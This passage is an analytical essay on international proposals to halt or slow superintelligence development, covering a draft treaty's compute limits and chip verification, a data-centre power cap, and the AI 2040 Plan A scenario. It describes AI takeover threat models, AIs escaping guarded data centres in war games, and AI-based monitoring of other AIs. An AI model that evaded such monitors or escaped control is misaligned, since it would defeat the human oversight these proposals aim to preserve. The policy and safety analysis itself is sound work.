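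To show that American race talk caused a Chinese race, researchers would first need to see China change course after the talk or the policies that followed from it. Xi demanded the high ground in AI in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so the rhetoric that spread after ChatGPT cannot explain his demand, though earlier American policy might. Chinese documents citing American statements as the reason for a new programme would be better evidence than timing alone, especially if officials wrote them for one another and not for the public.

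The kind of change matters too, because more spending on chips could be ordinary industrial policy or a response to export controls. In a race to superintelligence, the state might also pool several companies' compute, stop leading researchers from travelling, end the release of advanced models and put the work under military security. If China did these things soon after the United States launched a crash programme, that would be fairly strong evidence that the American programme had caused them.

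Even then, both countries might be reacting to the same technical breakthrough. Seeing whether China also slows down when the United States does would be a useful check, but the United States would have to slow down first.

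## 2024 to 2026: treaty proposals that would halt development

Between 2024 and 2026, campaigners and researchers proposed several treaties that would halt AI development in the United States and China at the same time, so neither would have to slow down first. None of these plans depends on one country being ahead, and countries would set the pace of development by agreement rather than competition. The hard parts are checking that everyone has stopped and deciding when work may start again.

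### Two calls for a halt

In 2024, the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. Countries would first ban the most dangerous work, such as building AI that improves other AI, and require licenses for large models. New international institutions would then keep rivalry between states or a rogue developer from causing the ban to collapse. In the last phase, scientists and engineers would learn to measure intelligence properly and to build AI that is safe by design. The order of the phases implies that development could resume only once this science exists and the international system is stable.

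ControlAI wanted national regulators with enough independence from politicians to shut down a company's training runs. That would be hard to arrange in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party and local officials gain from the growth of local companies. When China's central government set out to clean up the air in 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions until it sent its own inspectors. A treaty that relied on outside inspection would suit China better than one based on independent regulators. ControlAI has since worked mostly on national laws, and its *The Direct Institutional Plan* mentions draft bills for Britain and the United States.

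In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, as another signatory.

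The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, but the Statement has no time limit, so the length of a ban would depend on when its two conditions were met. The signatories did not say who would judge whether scientists agreed, or which country's public had to approve. Scientists still disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a consensus could take decades. The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reported that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the Statement and 5% support for the status quo. The poll suggests that a ban would be popular, but it does not show what would persuade people to lift it.

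### The draft agreement

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted a treaty to impose such a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. They presented a shorter version at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI.

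The United States and China would run the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council. The Council could act only if all its members agreed, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body that did the daily work. Other countries could join the treaty, but unless the Council later admitted some of them as members, the two governments could amend it for everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects the two countries' lead in AI and keeps decisions fast. They expect other countries to accept it in return for security and access to AI chips, or under the threat of sanctions. India or France might well see it as a deal between two rivals to control everyone else's computers.

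The main limits apply to the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Anyone may go ahead without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer must show its code and data in advance, use only listed methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
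| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless the technical body allows an exception |

Developers could also use no more than 10²³ FLOP to further train a model that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the 10²⁴ FLOP training limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which had used about three times that amount. People could keep using these models, partly because many are available for anyone to download and no treaty could recall the copies.

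Scher and colleagues set the limit below existing practice because nobody can predict the size at which a model becomes dangerous. They would rather limit capability directly, but no one can reliably measure it before training. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, gives an example cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times Scher and colleagues' limit. Aguirre would have the United States pause first and warn other countries that it might resume if they did not follow. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier proposals, recommends a treaty in which crossing a compute threshold brings closer oversight instead of a ban.

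A lower limit would mean giving up more of AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would forgo useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. The technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. These exceptions would recover only part of the loss, since much of what Amodei hopes AI will do for biology needs better general models. If a halt delayed a cure by ten years, people would die in that time whom the cure could have saved.

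They reply that no other industry is allowed to run anything close to a 10% risk of killing everyone. This is a good argument for people who think the risk is about that high. But in the 2023 survey they cite, only 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. A 1% risk of extinction might still justify a long delay, but people who think the risk is that low would probably want to end the halt sooner.

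Scher and colleagues suggest resuming development once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. A single project under international supervision might then go ahead. These conditions are more specific than the Statement's. But nobody can test a method on a superintelligence before one exists, so experts would have to rely on theory and on weaker models. Either government could also keep the halt in place indefinitely, because every change needs both governments' consent.

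A much shorter pause might be enough if AI could do the alignment research, as some companies hope. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem or trustworthy enough to be given it, and that building more capable ones brings back the danger. This is a sound reason not to rely on AI's help, but it also makes their plan more demanding, because people working without that help may need decades.

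### From a FLOP limit to chips and days

The time needed to break a limit depends on the number of chips and their speed:

days = FLOP limit ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × 86,400)

The draft uses Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as its unit. An H100 does about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second when it is busy half the time and running the low-precision arithmetic that developers often use for training. At that rate, a thousand H100s would do 10²⁴ calculations in about 11.7 days.

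| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have found every cluster this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could pass the lower threshold in a week but would need two years to pass the upper one. Few individuals own that many, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists.

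A low limit is much harder to enforce than a high one. A developer could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year using about 32 H100s, which would fit in a cupboard. Breaking Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would take about 32,000, and a site of that size is hard to hide. But the higher limit would also allow training runs more than 300 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

### Checking compliance, step by step

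Inspectors would start tracking new chips at the factories. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could use existing methods to follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, but it already lets international inspectors into its nuclear plants without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and could admit chip inspectors in the same way. China's own chip industry is growing, so inspectors would have to work in its factories too.

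To account for chips already sold, authorities could compare the sales records of chip makers and server companies with what owners declare. The records are less useful once a chip has been resold. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. If a government kept 100,000 of these in secret, it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁷ in about four months. Sales records might show that the chips were missing but not where they were. *AI 2040* later gave its own estimate of how many chips a country could hide.

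A data centre with 100,000 H100s, which use about 700 watts each, needs at least 70 megawatts and large power lines that satellites can see. Intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A cluster of 1,000 could sit inside an ordinary factory, and its heat and electricity use would not help much in finding it. The treaty text gives members 120 days to gather all their declared clusters into monitored sites, while the appendix allows a more believable two years to find the smallest clusters.

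The draft allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, because anyone inside a large data centre can see at once what it is. But every member of the Executive Council must consent to each inspection, so the United States or China could block inspections of its own sites. Scher and colleagues based this article on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council votes to stop it. They could copy that rule, but both governments might then refuse to sign. Under the present text, refusing an inspection would at least be a warning to the other side, and each side could still use its spies.

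Checking what the chips are doing is the least developed part of verifying a halt. Inspectors need to tell training from ordinary use, in which a finished model answers questions. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data with one another than ordinary use does, so slow cables between them could permit use and prevent large-scale training. Inspectors could also measure power and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could use cameras and tamper-evident seals, which are routine in nuclear inspections. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off while inspectors watched.

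In reinforcement learning, developers have a model produce huge numbers of answers, grade them and train the model on the results. Much of that work looks like ordinary use, which makes it harder to distinguish training from use.

Governments would prefer to monitor chips remotely rather than admit foreign inspectors. *Keep the Future Human* describes several options, including training methods that produce proof of the code and data used, and chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that controls able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress and kept the estimate. In the 2026 version, they still describe remote checks as at an early stage, and think owners could probably get around them if nobody else knew where the chips were.

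To make the treaty acceptable, the draft allows more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive military and intelligence sites. A government that wanted to hide a project would probably put it at one of these sites, where inspectors would depend most on technology that does not yet work well enough.

Scher and colleagues do not expect technical checks to catch every covert project, so they also rely on intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, who would get asylum for themselves and their families. A large secret project needs researchers, technicians and builders, some of whom may also fear superintelligence. Relying on whistleblowers is reasonable for a project with thousands of staff, but less so for a small team in a country that punishes leaks severely. The West learned the full scale of the huge Soviet biological weapons programme only from defectors, when the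 convention it violated was nearly 20 years old.

### Better algorithms and the ban on research

A limit on training compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. Sometimes it falls faster, and they credit the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with a sevenfold reduction.

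At the average rate of efficiency improvement, the cluster size that owners must declare would have to fall from 16 chips to one within about two and a half years to give the same protection. If efficiency improved by only 1.5 times a year, the threshold would have to reach one chip in about seven years. To keep it above one chip for 20 years, efficiency gains would have to stay below about 15% a year. Inspectors cannot limit those gains by counting chips, so a long halt on AI development needs some limit on research.

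The draft would restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it on scattered chips, improvements in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Officials would allow some of this research under supervision and prohibit anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the rest. Members would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

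Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. They compare the ban to existing controls on nuclear research. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban would discourage many even if inspectors missed some violations. They admit a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without anyone noticing.

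Counting researchers has become less useful since Scher and colleagues wrote this. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously able to advance superintelligence much through ordinary use, which made monitoring easier. METR has since credited AI with most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. If AI can do research, a small group could get the work of hundreds of people from a model it already has, on chips that inspectors have approved for ordinary use. Scher and colleagues had warned that delay would create this problem, and that controls on how people use models would be more intrusive than controls on training. Their claim that the agreement would have been technically sufficient if adopted at once is therefore weaker for one adopted in 2027.

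A research ban also has to exempt the safety research that the halt is meant to allow. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, calls this one of the trickiest parts of any restraint on AI. Training models on human feedback, for instance, began partly as a way to make AI safer, but it also made chatbots far more useful, so officials would have had trouble deciding whether to allow it.

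### A cap on data-centre power

In 2026 the blog Continuations published a much simpler plan. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. It argues that recursive self-improvement needs huge additions of computing capacity, so even a crude cap would cause a significant delay. Both countries could keep training models on their existing capacity, so the agreement would slow development rather than halt it.

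Inspectors could easily check a limit on large data centres. A gigawatt site is visible from space, gives off a lot of heat and, like a battleship in the 1920s, takes years to build. Governments would declare their sites, account for the chips and allow visits. The blog compares this to nuclear inspections, which it says have held for over fifty years. But those inspections mainly cover countries without nuclear weapons, whereas a power cap would have to restrain the two countries leading in AI.

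A gigawatt can supply roughly a million H100s, allowing for cooling and other equipment. Those chips could do 10²⁷ FLOP of training in about 12 days, so both countries could still train very large models at their existing sites under a cap on new ones.

| Activity | Cap on new data-centre power | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Building a gigawatt data centre | Limited and easy to see | Allowed if inspectors monitor it |
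| Moving existing chips from customers to training | Allowed | Prohibited above 10²⁴ FLOP, but requires checks inside the data centre |
| Replacing old chips with more efficient ones | Allowed | Inspectors track the chips; members ban research on better designs |
| Developing better algorithms | Allowed | Mostly banned, but hard to check |
| Running many small sites | Easy to miss if only large sites count | Owners must declare anything above 16 H100s; the smallest are hard to find |

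Companies would respond to a power cap by improving whatever it did not limit, as navies did when they built cruisers after 1922. If new chips did twice as many calculations per watt, a company could double its computing capacity without using more power. Algorithms that needed a third as much computation would let the same chips do three times as much work. The cap might therefore delay development only briefly, but it would be easier to agree on because inspectors would not need to see anyone's code or data.

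The plan's economic argument is that customers are years from making full use of existing models, while the cost of new data centres keeps growing. The companies would therefore all earn more by slowing together, but any company that slowed alone would lose out. The United States could use the time to improve its electricity supply, and China could use it to become less dependent on exports. The argument is plausible for companies that mainly want profits from today's products, but it gives no reason to slow down to a company or government that expects superintelligence to be worth far more than those products. According to the blog, share prices would probably fall, but a fall now would be better than a worse one after more borrowing.

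Other countries could build additional data centres to serve their own people. That would make the deal fairer, but American and Chinese companies might rent capacity there, so the cap would have to include the capacity each country's companies use abroad.

### Enforcing a halt and leaving it

Under the draft agreement, members would stop selling AI chips and the machines that make them to nonmembers. Nonmembers could still rent monitored chips over the internet unless members stopped this too. Scher and colleagues want every country covered because a partial halt would give only limited time. They estimate that China would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that another country would catch up with both within a couple of years. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher says racing ahead of China would leave only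 a couple of months to solve all the safety problems.

With credible evidence that any country was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions on it, sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, attack its data centres. Other members would agree not to retaliate as long as the attack was proportionate and ended when the danger did. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on a similar threat, but without agreed rules on when a state may carry it out. Written rules could prevent some mistakes, but they could also give a government an excuse to attack a rival for other reasons, even though the Executive Council would review each attack afterwards.

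This threat is much more believable against a country without nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but neither Israel nor the United States would lightly do the same to China. The United States and China would have to rely mainly on each other's fear of superintelligence, and on the expectation that if one resumed development, the other would too.

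Centralised control over chips and researchers could also help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people might control a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. That comparison is fair if the halt prevents such an outcome, but it does less to reassure people who would live under the new controls for decades. Carlsmith considers concentrated power one of the main ways international restraint could do more harm than good.

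A halt could also collapse. The AI Futures Project's warning about "dry tinder" applies here, because members could keep making chips to run existing models. If the stock grew by 30% a year, the world would have about 14 times as many chips after ten years, all available for training if the treaty ended. The draft lets the Executive Council cap production, and at 5% growth a year the stock would be only about 1.6 times as large. The research ban would also help, since developers would not have ten years of better algorithms to use. Destroying the chips and factories would be safer, because rebuilding them might take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues thought the added safety did not justify losing existing AI services.

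A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment. This requirement is the least convincing part of the draft. A small country might comply under pressure, but a superpower leaving to build superintelligence would have every reason to keep its chips, and nobody could safely take them by force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawal is hard to prevent, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let each side permanently shut down the other's chips, or placing the most important data centres in third countries. Either would make leaving much less attractive, but the switches would require each government to trust its rival not to use them in an ordinary dispute.

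Two governments might keep such a deal without much enforcement if the race is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Carlsmith gives figures under which it could be one. If the risk of extinction is 50% when your country builds superintelligence first, 60% when its rival does, and 10% when neither rushes, then racing against a rival that holds back adds 40 percentage points to the risk. This holds only if both governments believe something like these numbers. A government that thought the danger was imaginary might not want a mutual slowdown at all. The draft also has no end date, so it would have to survive every change of leader in both countries, including the election of an American president who had campaigned against it.

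## July 2026: a scenario built on an agreed slowdown

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026, with more than a dozen supplements on the details. It describes year by year how governments might live under agreed rules for ten years, which a draft treaty does not do. The United States and China stop racing, as the treaty drafters want, but AI keeps improving under a limit that the two countries raise together. Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth. Larsen is one of the scenario's six writers, but the claim is fair, since the similarly detailed *AI 2027* was a forecast rather than a plan.

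*AI 2040* is a recommendation, so its American government makes only good choices. Other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart the United States when that benefits them. According to Lawfare, the writers call this method "scenario scrutiny" because it tests a policy by spelling out how it might work in practice. Some readers could not tell which parts were advice. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that July, Kokotajlo explained that only the main policies are recommendations and the rest predicts what would follow from them. For example, the United States shares its AI wealth with foreigners but pays them less than it pays its own citizens. The writers expect this but would not choose it.

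They put the chance that governments adopt anything like Plan A at 5 to 20%. Even then, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### The deal of 2029

In the scenario, 2027 and 2028 look much like 2026, except that AI companies are richer and AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 election. In 2029, about a year before companies would have automated their own research, the new president proposes joint rules and China accepts. Both governments fear that events are moving too fast. China also knows it is behind, and Astral Codex Ten describes the deal as an enforced tie that works in China's favour.

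The two countries start by taking joint control of new chip supplies, declaring where all their existing chips are, and moving those chips into licensed data centres that the other side can audit. These checks resemble those in the draft treaty, but the scenario relies more on monitoring devices that engineers have yet to build.

Developers stop training new models for about six months while engineers install the devices. Customers can keep using existing models, because the older data centres get equipment that prevents large training runs. Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first devices would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Without the devices, governments could still switch the chips off and send inspectors to check by touch that the chips were cold, but customers would lose their AI services for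 perhaps 6 to 18 months. Governments that might want a deal in 2029 therefore have good reason to pay for the devices now.

Smuggling could ruin the deal even if both governments were honest. If China did not know where its smuggled chips were, it could not prove that they weren't being used in a secret project. Kokotajlo therefore wants the United States to either enforce its export controls or repeal them.

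### What the missing chips could do

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could use sales records and the size of most data centres to locate 98.5% of existing chips. The planners then assume the worst case, in which one government has gathered the remaining 1.5% into a covert project. In one branch of the scenario, the Chinese Communist Party builds such a project under a hydroelectric power station.

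They calculate that a covert project would need more than a decade before it could gain a decisive strategic advantage. A rough check gives a similar answer. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, reports in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the group expects ten times as much compute to make recursive self-improvement about five times as fast. A member of the group, replying to a reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of objections by the blogger Zvi, said a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. If the same relationship holds for smaller amounts of compute, the project would need about 11 years to do what a leading company could have done in one.

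The same reply gave around a 10% chance that a covert project would build AI better than top human experts before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by then. The planners therefore worry more about an open breakdown than about hidden chips.

People who expect small projects to advance quickly might doubt these figures. Kokotajlo answers that if a covert project could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips, the leading companies could do it in months with all of theirs, and the race would be even more dangerous than he thinks. That is a good reason to want a slowdown, but it does not make one easier to enforce.

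### Published research and a shared ceiling

Under the scenario's "total research transparency," companies publish how they train their models and post records of their research as it happens, but keep the finished models and customers' conversations private. Other companies can then catch up, and outsiders can check whether a developer has given its AI hidden loyalties. Rivals also have an incentive to report anything dangerous. Monthly audits, by contrast, would give a company weeks between visits in which to break the rules.

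Kokotajlo pushed for this policy, while some of his co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He thinks it is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen.

Each government still regulates its own companies. Suppose a Chinese company develops AI that learns quickly on the job, and this breaks the methods that keep it safe. If China's regulator approves the work and the United States objects, the two governments argue. The United States can threaten tariffs or, if it is frightened enough, threaten to destroy China's new data centres. Over a year or two, other countries with large AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain join what becomes the Consortium.

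From the early 2030s, the United States and China raise the ceiling on model capability at the same time and by the same amount. Companies such as Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train models and compete to sell access to them worldwide. But a company gains little by rushing, because it cannot go above the ceiling and has to publish its methods.

Published methods would help covert projects too. If better algorithms let the project described above use a tenth of the compute, it would take about two years instead of 11. The Consortium therefore gets most of its progress from more compute, which a covert project cannot copy, and bans companies from using algorithms it considers too dangerous. Kokotajlo adds that China probably steals many American algorithms already, so publishing them gives away less than it seems to. This is plausible for China, but publication would still let a covert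 project download algorithms it would otherwise have to steal or develop.

### The stop near human level

In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, the Consortium stops raising the ceiling. The writers think people could control AI at this level even if it had the wrong goals. It would run in guarded data centres whose outside connections were so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor it and report anything suspicious to people. The Consortium stops at this level because nobody expects these precautions to contain a superintelligence.

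The AIs then spend several years on the alignment problem. Kokotajlo doubts people could solve it alone in a decade, but thinks a billion trustworthy AIs working at 100 times human speed might do so in a few years. If they fail, the stop can continue indefinitely. If they succeed, governments give AI control over things like nuclear weapons in about 2040, so that no leader can use them in a coup, while people still decide policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

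One reader of Zvi's survey objected that millions of AIs this capable would escape human control however closely people watched them. The group replied that both legal and secret attempts to build a superintelligence would face severe limits. This addresses people who break the rules but not AIs that outwit their guards. The group thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake, especially in the early years, when they have the least experience.

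Even with the slowdown, the economy in the scenario grows by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Americans live partly on a citizens' dividend, which rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

### Data centres in reach of the rival

The deal allows a huge increase in compute, which would be "dry tinder" for a new race if the agreement collapsed. The scenario therefore proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's new data centres, a threat it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

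In the scenario, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal breaks down, each can quickly send troops to seize the other's sites. The owners would presumably destroy their chips before they could be captured, so the compute would be gone without missile strikes on US soil. The new chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them a coded message. Buterin proposed something similar, but in his version the messages would be signatures from international bodies, and withholding them would switch off every country's chips together.

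Zvi calls this a version of MAIM, the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and others proposed. The main difference is that the two countries agree on the targets in advance and put them where an attack is less likely to start a wider war.

When the interviewer at 80,000 Hours doubted that Canadians would agree to host the data centres, Kokotajlo said another country could do so in return for money and influence over AI. But the host has to be somewhere the rival can reach quickly, which rules out most of the world. The host could also seize the data centres itself.

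### Why growth needs a limit too

If AI and robots can run most of an economy, a country could overtake its rival without breaking any limit on AI. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 150% a year and the other by 100%. The first multiplies by 2.5 each year and the second by 2, so the gap widens by a quarter every year. After three years the first economy is about twice as large, and after ten years it is about nine times as large:

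(2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

If two economies started at the same size and grew at ordinary rates of 5% and 2% a year, the faster one would be only about a third larger after ten years. The writers fear that a ninefold advantage would let one country crush the other, so the slower-growing country would have good reason to leave the deal or attack while it still could.

In the scenario, each economy may at most double each year. Countries trade permits for compute within this limit and confine AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties can inspect. A deal that began with chips therefore has to cover factories and robots as well. The shared limit also preserves any existing relative gap, because two economies that double every year stay in the same proportion.

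### The alternatives and the case against a halt

The scenario compares Plan A with four other choices the president could make in 2029:

- **Plan D**, for "default" or "do nothing". Companies race one another and China as fast as they can, and let AI take over the research.
- **Plan C**. The United States adds safety rules but keeps the delay to a few months, so that it stays ahead of China.
- **Plan B**. The United States adds similar rules and also sabotages Chinese AI to win more time.
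- **Plan S**, for "shut it all down". Countries agree to stop making AI more capable.

These plans also have short scenarios. In those for B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States will not let China check American compliance. These races therefore result from an American choice as well as Chinese ambition.

Plan S is the most serious alternative to Plan A. The writers think it might prevent both AI takeover and dictatorship better than Plan A if it lasted, but their main objection is that it would not last. Astral Codex Ten points to the START treaties, which held for a few decades, and to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. If Plan A has a 50% chance of surviving ten years and the yearly risk of collapse stays the same, a similar deal would have a 25% chance of surviving twenty. Governments would therefore do better to use the time to solve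 alignment than to wait for a safer moment that might never come.

A halt has other problems that grow with time. A covert project would slowly gain on the halted legal projects, whereas under Plan A the legal projects can speed up to stay ahead. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous system might eventually need only the hardware of a university laboratory. Meanwhile, people would go without cures and other benefits of more advanced AI, and would still face the risk of pandemics and nuclear war.

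None of this proves that a halt would collapse sooner than Plan A, which requires governments to agree on much more. Banning new models is simpler than agreeing every year on how capable they may become. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced such deals could stay stable for decades. His team's modelling found that the best length for a slowdown was fairly close to ten years, but he would adjust the length as evidence came in.

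The team has also tested its ideas in about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In roughly two of them, however, governments limited compute without checking how developers used it. Researchers made little progress on alignment, a new American administration lifted the limits, and AI took over. In another game, alignment succeeded, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. The games can reveal ways a plan could fail, but they are poor evidence of how likely it is to work, because the person playing the AIs often decides whether the AIs are trustworthy.

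### What a broken deal would leave behind

Davidson's main criticism is that Plan A could make a later race much more dangerous. He uses the writers' own figures for how much compute the deal would allow, and their estimate that each tenfold increase makes recursive self-improvement five times as fast:

| When the deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of recursive self-improvement | Time for what would have taken a year in 2030 |
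|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | About 14 hours |

A country that broke the deal could also start using all the published algorithms the Consortium had banned. By then many more companies and countries would have enough compute to try, and each might race for fear that another would do so first.

The scenario relies on mutually assured compute destruction to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a country from attacking. Here, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing one that broke the deal. If the United States cheated, China could not destroy American data centres without losing its own. To keep the United States from soon rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots,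 which by the late 2030s would make up most of both economies. If China hesitated for a few days, it might be too late.

Kokotajlo replied that the cost is deliberate, because governments should not destroy compute over a trade dispute. A government that decided not to act would presumably have judged the danger tolerable. He admits that the government might be wrong, or might lose its nerve when the danger was real but uncertain. Even so, he thinks the world would be better off than without the deal, since scientists would have had several more years to study AI. He and Davidson mainly disagree about whether scientists would have learned enough in that time to make up for a race 25 times as fast.

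The answer depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If extinction were already 99% likely, a faster race could hardly make things worse. But Forethought argues that if the risk were 10% and a shortage of compute would have kept AI from improving itself quickly, Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

Davidson would start with the reverse of Plan A, banning new data centres and chip factories while letting algorithms improve slowly. If that deal failed, countries would need years to build more compute. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable variant but prefers his own, because governments can destroy chips but cannot make people forget an algorithm. He also thinks new kinds of AI are more likely to defeat existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones, and that extra compute would let developers use a safe design even if it were ten times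 less efficient. Davidson accepts much of this, but points out that a country could easily add data centres later, while few would agree to demolish them. That is a good argument for starting with Davidson's version, unless covert projects turn out to be the greater danger. Such projects could copy better algorithms much more easily than obtain more chips.

### Politics, monitoring and slower progress

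Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that inspections cannot make a deal work if one side finds its benefits unacceptable. In the scenario, Chinese leaders change their minds once they understand superintelligence. Friedman thinks they might understand it well and still prefer having their own weaker AI to joining an international system that exposed their research and reduced the Party's control.

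American politics could be just as difficult. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a government that feared the AI companies would leave them in private hands when it could win votes by taking them over. Kokotajlo argues that crises change what governments will consider, though he does not claim that the deal is likely. He cites the American alliance with the Soviet Union after the German invasion, and the Trump administration's sudden move in 2026 from opposing AI regulation to restricting an Anthropic model. The wartime alliance is a mixed precedent because it formed only after an attack. Leaders in the team's war games also often agreed to shut AI down, but usually after it had escaped.

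Other critics object to the surveillance. Ramez Naam considers the controls on computing authoritarian. Zvi replies that democracies accepted stricter limits during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that most people who make this objection do not expect superintelligence. The second point may be true, but it does not show that the controls would be safe. Kokotajlo answers more convincingly that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres, so nobody would need to search laptops. He also says that published research would make it harder for a president or chief executive to use AI secretly for their own ends. Monitoring can stay this limited only while dangerous AI needs a large data centre, which is another reason the writers are in a hurry.

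The plan also assumes that superintelligence is near. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. Zvi agrees that superintelligence is probably coming soon, but says a plan this disruptive would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked how the plan would adapt to slower progress. The ceiling itself would do little harm if AI stayed far below it, but governments would already have paused training, published valuable research and moved data centres abroad. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, thinks AI will spread through the economy much more slowly than the scenario shows. If he is right, there is less need to limit growth, but the reasons for limiting AI research are largely unchanged.

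### The four questions, and China's reasons to sign

Plan A is an agreed slowdown, with a short pause at the beginning and a longer one near human level. The agreement binds both rivals and eventually every country with a large AI programme. If one of them breaks it, the others can destroy its compute if they are willing to lose their own. The parties still move faster than they might like because they fear covert projects and the agreement's collapse. The good ending does not require either rival to be ahead. Plan A tries to bring dozens of companies up to the same level, although the United States keeps more compute throughout.

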